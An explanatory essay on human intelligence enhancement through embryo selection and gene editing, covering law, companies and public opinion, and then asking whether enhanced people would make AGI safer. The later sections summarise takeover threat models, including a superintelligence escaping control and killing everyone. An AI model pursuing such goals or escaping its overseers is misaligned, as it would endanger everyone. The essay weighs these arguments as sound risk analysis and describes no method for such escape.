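The law on germline editing is stricter. A review by Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants, though some countries, including the United Kingdom, have not joined it. In the United States, a clause in the annual budget bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would produce a child from an edited embryo, but a future Congress could leave the clause out.

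China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. In 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical use of such editing while governments decided whether and how to allow it. In 2025, three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

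Companies have nevertheless begun preparing. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Firms in this field say that editing an embryo might eventually cost as little as $5,000. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes her laboratory in New York, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Tie says she wants only to prevent inherited disease, and she hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban.

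Critics doubt that the industry will limit itself to disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies' real business is improving babies. He offered no proof of their intentions, but a company that learned to correct one gene safely would have solved part of the problem of changing hundreds, whatever its founders wanted. The bioethicist Alta Charo fears that unregulated clinics will open in countries with looser rules, so an American or European ban could drive some patients abroad.

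### What the public thinks

Most people distinguish between preventing disease and raising intelligence. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a 2024 survey in which nearly three quarters of American adults supported using polygenic scores to screen embryos, but only about a third approved of using them to predict traits unrelated to disease. Nearly everyone had some concern about the consequences. Gene editing for intelligence has even less support. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 19% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make it more intelligent, compared with 72% for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth.

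Opinion on editing a baby's genes to raise intelligence differs between countries. In a Pew survey of 20 countries, a median of 14% thought it was appropriate, but in India 64% did. If laws follow opinion, some countries may allow such editing while others ban it.

People may also be more willing to use a technology than to approve of it. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and could screen their embryos for free to slightly improve the child's chance of attending a leading university. About 38% said they would probably do so. People told that 90% of others in their position used such a service were more willing to use it than people told that 10% did.

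## Would enhanced humans make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

Embryo selection and gene editing are slow ways to increase intelligence, and AI may surpass human intelligence first. Some advocates think this makes human enhancement more urgent. They fear that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, before anyone knows how to control it, and they hope that more intelligent people could work out how. Others expect AI to supply the extra intelligence long before an enhanced child could finish university.

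### Enhanced people and the alignment problem

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or humanity intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks today's researchers are nowhere near achieving it for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. He and his colleague Nate Soares set out the danger in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review of the same name summarises their argument that a superintelligence would have both a reason to kill everyone and the ability to, so it would do so. Intelligence alone wouldn't make it kind, because a highly intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal. But if progress in AI stops short of superintelligence, the predicted disaster won't happen.

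Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to enhance people as well. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might recognise their own blind spots and develop a theory of intelligence that works for alignment on the first try. They would also come "pre-aligned", since they would share basic motives with other people, who could usually follow their reasoning and would have some chance of telling the kind ones from the callous ones.

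Enhanced people would share motives with other humans, which is a good reason to trust them more than equally capable machines. It is less clear that anyone could tell which of them were kind, since intelligence is almost unrelated to callousness and a clever manipulator is hard to spot. One or two steps beyond Einstein is also a far larger enhancement than anything now on sale, such as choosing among ten embryos, which adds about 3 IQ points.

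Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that researchers are not remotely on track to solve it in time. In *New cause area* (2026), a post and discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that an extra dollar would do more good supporting human intelligence amplification or a global ban on AGI research than funding more alignment research. He isn't sure that enhanced people would solve alignment, and thinks they might find another way to make the world safe.

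He has written two blog posts on the question, covering the benefits in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and the dangers in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He says he favours enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

### The assumption that AGI would kill everyone

Benson-Tilsen's analysis starts from several assumptions:

- If anyone builds AGI before someone has solved alignment, everyone dies.
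- Alignment is extremely difficult.
- People will keep trying to build AGI unless their reasons for doing so disappear or they find very strong reasons to stop.
- There is a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and also a substantial chance that it will take many decades.

Many people who worry about AI reject the first assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40%. He recommends many measures at once, including some to slow AI down, rather than relying entirely on stopping it.

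Enhancing humans could achieve more if the risk from advanced AI is high. If enhanced people could remove a tenth of the danger, they would lower a 95% risk of extinction by 9.5 percentage points but a 5% risk by only half a point. Assuming a 95% risk also makes every advance towards AGI harmful, whereas someone who puts the risk at 5% might welcome some advances for the diseases they could help cure.

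People who take the danger seriously can still have other reasons to support or oppose enhancement. In a Washington Post interview quoted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, Nick Bostrom said he didn't think enhancement should be judged solely by its influence on AI.

### Problems that allow only one attempt

Benson-Tilsen's main argument for enhancement is that doing great good usually takes more ideas than doing great harm, as surgery takes more knowledge than stabbing. He thinks this difference is especially large for AGI because alignment is a *one-shot* problem, meaning that people would get no second chance if a dangerous system escaped control. People trying to build AGI can learn by trial and error, since a system that is too weak does no great harm. Those trying to align it would have to anticipate serious failures through theory, and he expects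 more intelligent people to be better at that.

The argument is weaker if developers can solve alignment in stages. They can already test methods on existing systems and correct what goes wrong, so the final system might differ only slightly from one they understood well. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would work because he thinks most of the important problems will appear only in actual AGI. If he is right, the world needs exceptional theorists, but if the problems appear earlier and in milder forms, many competent engineers with enough time might do just as well.

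### Less reason to build AGI, and more credible warnings

People who want AGI often say that it would cure diseases, lengthen lives and make goods cheaper. Benson-Tilsen replies that millions of human geniuses could do the same without the danger. If they were already curing cancer, fewer people would want to risk building AGI, and companies would find it harder to justify.

A reader objected that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect machines to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than enhanced humans, not because there is a shortage of clever people. Benson-Tilsen answered that he was thinking about what would happen if governments proposed a global ban on AGI. He said people would ask whether the ban would deprive them of a cure for cancer, and advocates could point to human enhancement as a safer way of finding one. This is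 a better argument about public support for a ban than about the motives of companies, which would still want an advantage over their competitors.

He also thinks a richer society would treat gifted children better. He suspects that some gifted people go into AI because they were bullied or stifled at school, and so grew up looking for powerful things they could do without anyone's permission. With more gifted classmates, they might prefer to do science with other people instead of trying to build an AI scientist. He admits that this is speculative and could describe 4% or 40% of AI researchers.

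Greater intelligence might also make warnings more persuasive. At present, an AI researcher can dismiss a warning from someone who knows less about AI. That would be harder if a large group of people who were obviously more able and better informed nearly all said AGI was too dangerous to build. The researchers themselves might also understand the danger more vividly. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who sees the first thousand cases of a disease, understands exponential growth, and is afraid before anyone else.

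Recent history gives some reason to doubt that understanding the dangers of AI would make developers more cautious. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more powerful systems. Each could reason that a less careful rival would build them anyway. Knowing about the danger doesn't remove that incentive, although a more intelligent group might be better at negotiating an agreement to remove it.

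### Which research would speed up more?

Enhanced people could also choose to build AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AI capabilities research into two kinds. "Red" research scales up ideas that already work, using large data centres, while "Blue" research looks for fundamentally new ideas. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more directly, because Blue research depends most on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since a few people can do it with ordinary computers. Red research needs money and chips as well as ideas, but its high salaries and prestige attract able people.

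Alignment research might gain less from the same increase in talent, for several reasons:

- Capabilities researchers can run experiments and see what works. Alignment researchers can't yet study the system they are most worried about.
- A new training method can be combined with many existing systems, so one advance leads to others. An advance in alignment is often the discovery that an approach can't work, which narrows the search but gives people less to build on.
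- Many teams can work on capabilities at once. In alignment, people have to understand the known obstacles before they can contribute, so newcomers often repeat old mistakes.
- Alignment depends more on patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which may have little to do with IQ.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the last point. Suppose enhancement makes work that depends on IQ four times as fast and leaves other work unchanged. If 90% of capabilities research depends on IQ, it would take 0.1 + 0.9/4, or about a third, of the original time. If only half of alignment research depends on IQ, it would take 0.5 + 0.5/4, or five eighths. If AGI was 20 years away and solving alignment was 40 years away, enhancement would reduce these to 6.5 and 25 years. AGI would arrive before alignment was solved with or without enhancement, but if unaligned AGI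 kills everyone, enhancement would make that happen 13.5 years sooner.

Even an equal speed-up wouldn't help in this example, because alignment starts out further from its goal. But if a ban has stopped capabilities research, enhancement shortens the time the ban has to last from 40 years to 25. This is why Yudkowsky proposes enhancement as a way out after governments have delayed AGI, and why his proposal is much stronger than a plan to enhance people and let the race continue.

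Benson-Tilsen also suggests that alignment needs more extremely able people, whereas capabilities research can use many people only somewhat more able than average. A small rise in average IQ might therefore be less dangerous than it first appears, because the number of people at the very top would grow by the largest proportion. But even after a 5-point rise, there would be almost 400 people above IQ 130 for each person above 160, so capabilities research would still have far more people to recruit from.

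### Regulators and the first enhanced generation

Laws could prevent enhanced researchers from building AGI, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancement would help legislators as much as it would help the researchers. Persuading the public takes patient explanation more than new ideas. Ministers have other problems, and countries need time to negotiate. Most people now alive would never receive strong enhancement, so they would take as long as before to think through the danger and decide what to do.

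He fears that regulators might then be unable to stop AGI researchers, just as they fail to stop some people from evading taxes or copying films illegally. Disputes over enhancement could make this more likely by distracting governments or setting countries against one another. He uses the reversal test himself to argue for enhancement, but he treats the risk of weakening existing controls as an answer to it.

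The first enhanced people might also be unusually willing to take risks. If enhancement remains controversial, the parents who choose it may be overconfident, hostile to regulation or keen to enlist their children in a cause, and might pass on those attitudes. If people persecuted the children for being enhanced, some of the children might grow up caring less about society. Overconfidence in a close-knit enhanced group would be especially dangerous if most of its members worked on AI.

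Wide access would reduce some of these dangers. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a technology available to everyone also strengthens the majority who want to restrain a reckless few. But the majority would have to act in time, and a few people could build AGI while the others were still debating legislation.

His general reply to such objections is that if society directs its ablest people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem, and solving it may take more intelligence. He says the same of encouraging wisdom and negotiating a lasting ban. This is reasonable, but the enhanced people would have to fix the incentives before those incentives drew too many of them into building AGI.

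### Why so few very intelligent people work on the danger

One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that, if his IQ was 145, about 11 million people were more intelligent than he was. Almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were not trying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Ten years ago they might never have heard of the risk, but ignorance is no longer a good excuse. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to recognise which problems matter most and act on them. If so, enhancement might give humanity harder strategic problems without making anyone better at solving them.

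Other commenters thought 11 million was too high, but the argument would be much the same with 1 million. The argument assumes that these people are making a mistake, but some may have considered the danger and decided it was small, or that they could do more good elsewhere.

The reader who raised the point said his view of enhancement probably depended most on how strategically competent an enhanced society would be. Benson-Tilsen tentatively replied that strategic competence requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has yet identified. He suggested that people with those traits can do much more with a higher IQ, while people without them can partly compensate by thinking harder, though not very efficiently. He concluded that enhancement would still be valuable, but that parents, teachers and researchers should also learn how to encourage the other traits.

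His reply can be right even if intelligence and the other traits are unrelated. If one person in 1,000 has the other traits, so do about 11,000 of the 11 million very intelligent people. Increasing the number of very intelligent people tenfold would raise that to about 110,000. But if one in 100 of the 11 million would help to build AGI, the number of builders would also grow tenfold, from 110,000 to 1.1 million, and there would still be ten of them for each person with the other traits. Enhancement would therefore help only if a larger number of competent people could achieve something that a few can't, such as solving alignment or negotiating a treaty, before the larger number of builders succeeded.

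### State risk and step risk

Enhancement could also change AI risk by speeding up technology in general. Whether that would be good depends on a distinction between state risks and step risks, which comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and is described in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A *state risk* comes from being in a condition, so the total grows with time spent in it. A family living below a volcano faces a state risk, because an eruption is more likely in the next 20 years than in the next ten. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition. If the family leaves by an icy mountain road, the danger of the drive doesn't depend on how long they lived there, though it may depend on whether they fitted snow chains.

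Asteroids are a state risk for humanity, and AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If a successful transition to superintelligence would protect people from the other dangers, the total risk is

total = 1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵀ* × (1 − *s*)

where *r* is the yearly state risk, *T* is the number of years before the transition, and *s* is the step risk of the transition itself. The table uses an invented state risk of 0.2% a year.

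| Years before the AI transition | State risk over that time | Risk of the transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 10% | 19% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 20% | 28% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 5% | 14% |

If enhancement doubled the speed of all technology, the transition would come in 50 years instead of 100, halving the time we are exposed to other dangers. On these numbers, that would reduce the total risk unless the faster pace raised the risk of the transition from 10% to almost 19%. If the yearly risk from those other dangers were ten times smaller, a rise of about one percentage point in the transition risk would cancel the benefit.

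The value of speed therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks to be low relative to the step risk from AI. The notes mention the "Great Filter" as a reason to doubt this. We see no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop nearly all of them from spreading through space. An AI system that destroyed its makers might well spread in their place, which suggests that if the obstacle lies ahead of us, it could be some other danger.

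If Bostrom is right about the state risks, enhancement matters mainly through its effect on *s*, the risk of the transition. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's arguments, includes both the argument that cognitive enhancement could prepare people for superintelligence and the argument that it is dangerous to the extent that it leads to superintelligence.

Lowering the transition risk might also tempt people to go ahead sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more. Spreading safety techniques therefore might not always make everyone safer. If enhanced researchers reduced the risk of a particular system from 40% to 10%, a company that would have waited might decide to release it. Humanity would then face a 10% risk that it could have avoided,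 at least for a while.

### AI as the quicker source of intelligence

Many people expect AI to provide the benefits that advocates want from enhanced people. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility of "a century in a decade", with as much discovery in ten years as the world saw between 1925 and 2025. A passage quoted in *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* predicts that the combined research effort of people and AI will grow far faster than before even if AI progress slows to a hundredth of its present rate. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, while enhanced children would need years to grow up and go to school.

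A reader of *New cause area* suggested developing safe, aligned AI first and then using it to find better ways to enhance people. That would be the obvious order if alignment were nearly solved, but otherwise the plan requires solving alignment without the enhanced people who are supposed to solve it.

Waiting also has a downside for people alive today. A 60-year-old in 2026 would be 86 by the time a child born in 2027 turned 25. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It considers only the interests of existing people, who will die of old age or disease unless medicine improves greatly, and finds that they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

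That conclusion doesn't settle whether humanity should hurry. Bostrom set aside the aim of minimising existential risk, and in the version posted for online discussion he says other important factors would affect the best date. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. If future generations count, the patient in Bostrom's comparison is deciding whether to have an operation that also risks everyone else's life.

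### Would enhanced people arrive in time?

A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. Benson-Tilsen would allow a little less time for a child to mature, because the mathematician John von Neumann was contributing significantly by about 20. But a child selected from ten embryos in 2026 would gain only a few IQ points, so strongly enhanced children would have to come later. Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly develop the necessary reproductive technology in five to ten years. If so, the first such children might be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 25 between 2057 and 2062.

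Another reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* made a wild guess of about 50 years. He expected scientists to wait until a lightly modified generation had grown up safely before trying for gains of even 20 or 30 points. His estimate is more realistic if regulators insist on knowing how the children turn out.

Forecasts of AI cover a wide range and don't all predict the same event:

- *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes plausible paths to superintelligence before 2028. The child born in 2027 would still be a baby.
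- In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord puts transformative AI probably about a decade away, when the child would be nine. He argues for "broad timelines", which means taking a wide range of dates seriously.
- The reader who guessed 50 years for enhancement expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. At the latest, the child would be about 29.
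- Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, when the child would be 20. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

Enhanced children would come too late for most of these dates. Benson-Tilsen replies in *New cause area* that nobody should be more than 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years. Even if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, he thinks having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 could reduce existential risk by roughly one percentage point.

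A simple model gives a similar answer. It assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that enhanced people would reduce the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points if they were ready before AGI arrived. Having them ready ten years earlier matters only if AGI arrives during those ten years.

| Years until AGI has an even chance of having arrived | Chance that it takes more than 25 years | Chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now | Reduction in extinction risk |
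|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.06 points |
| 10 | 18% | 3% | 0.6 points |
| 15 | 31% | 6% | 1.2 points |
| 30 | 56% | 8% | 1.6 points |

One percentage point would be a very large benefit, equivalent to an expected 80 million lives among people alive today. But the model's assumption of a constant yearly chance favors enhancement, because it always leaves substantial probability on late dates. The 20-point reduction is also a guess, and would be zero or negative if enhanced people mostly sped up capabilities research.

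A slowdown in AI would help more than faster biology. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority, but says people would still need "an out", since a pause can't last forever. To make time for enhanced children, it would have to last until at least the 2050s. Ord thinks a treaty on superintelligence is possible, and countries have kept some agreements for that long. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested their first nuclear weapons since then. If a single unaligned AGI would kill everyone, a treaty on AGI would have to stop anyone from building one.

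A method that worked on adults could help much sooner. If surgeons could implant something in 2035 that greatly improved reasoning, experienced alignment researchers could use it that year, and a pause of about a decade might be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetic methods, but regards them as speculative and in some cases dangerous. These methods are also harder to test beforehand. Geneticists can compare the genes and abilities of existing people, but nobody knows what a new brain drug would do to human creativity. Scientists could try the drug on chimpanzees, but improvement at a task such as fishing for termites wouldn't show whether the drug would make a person better at alignment research.
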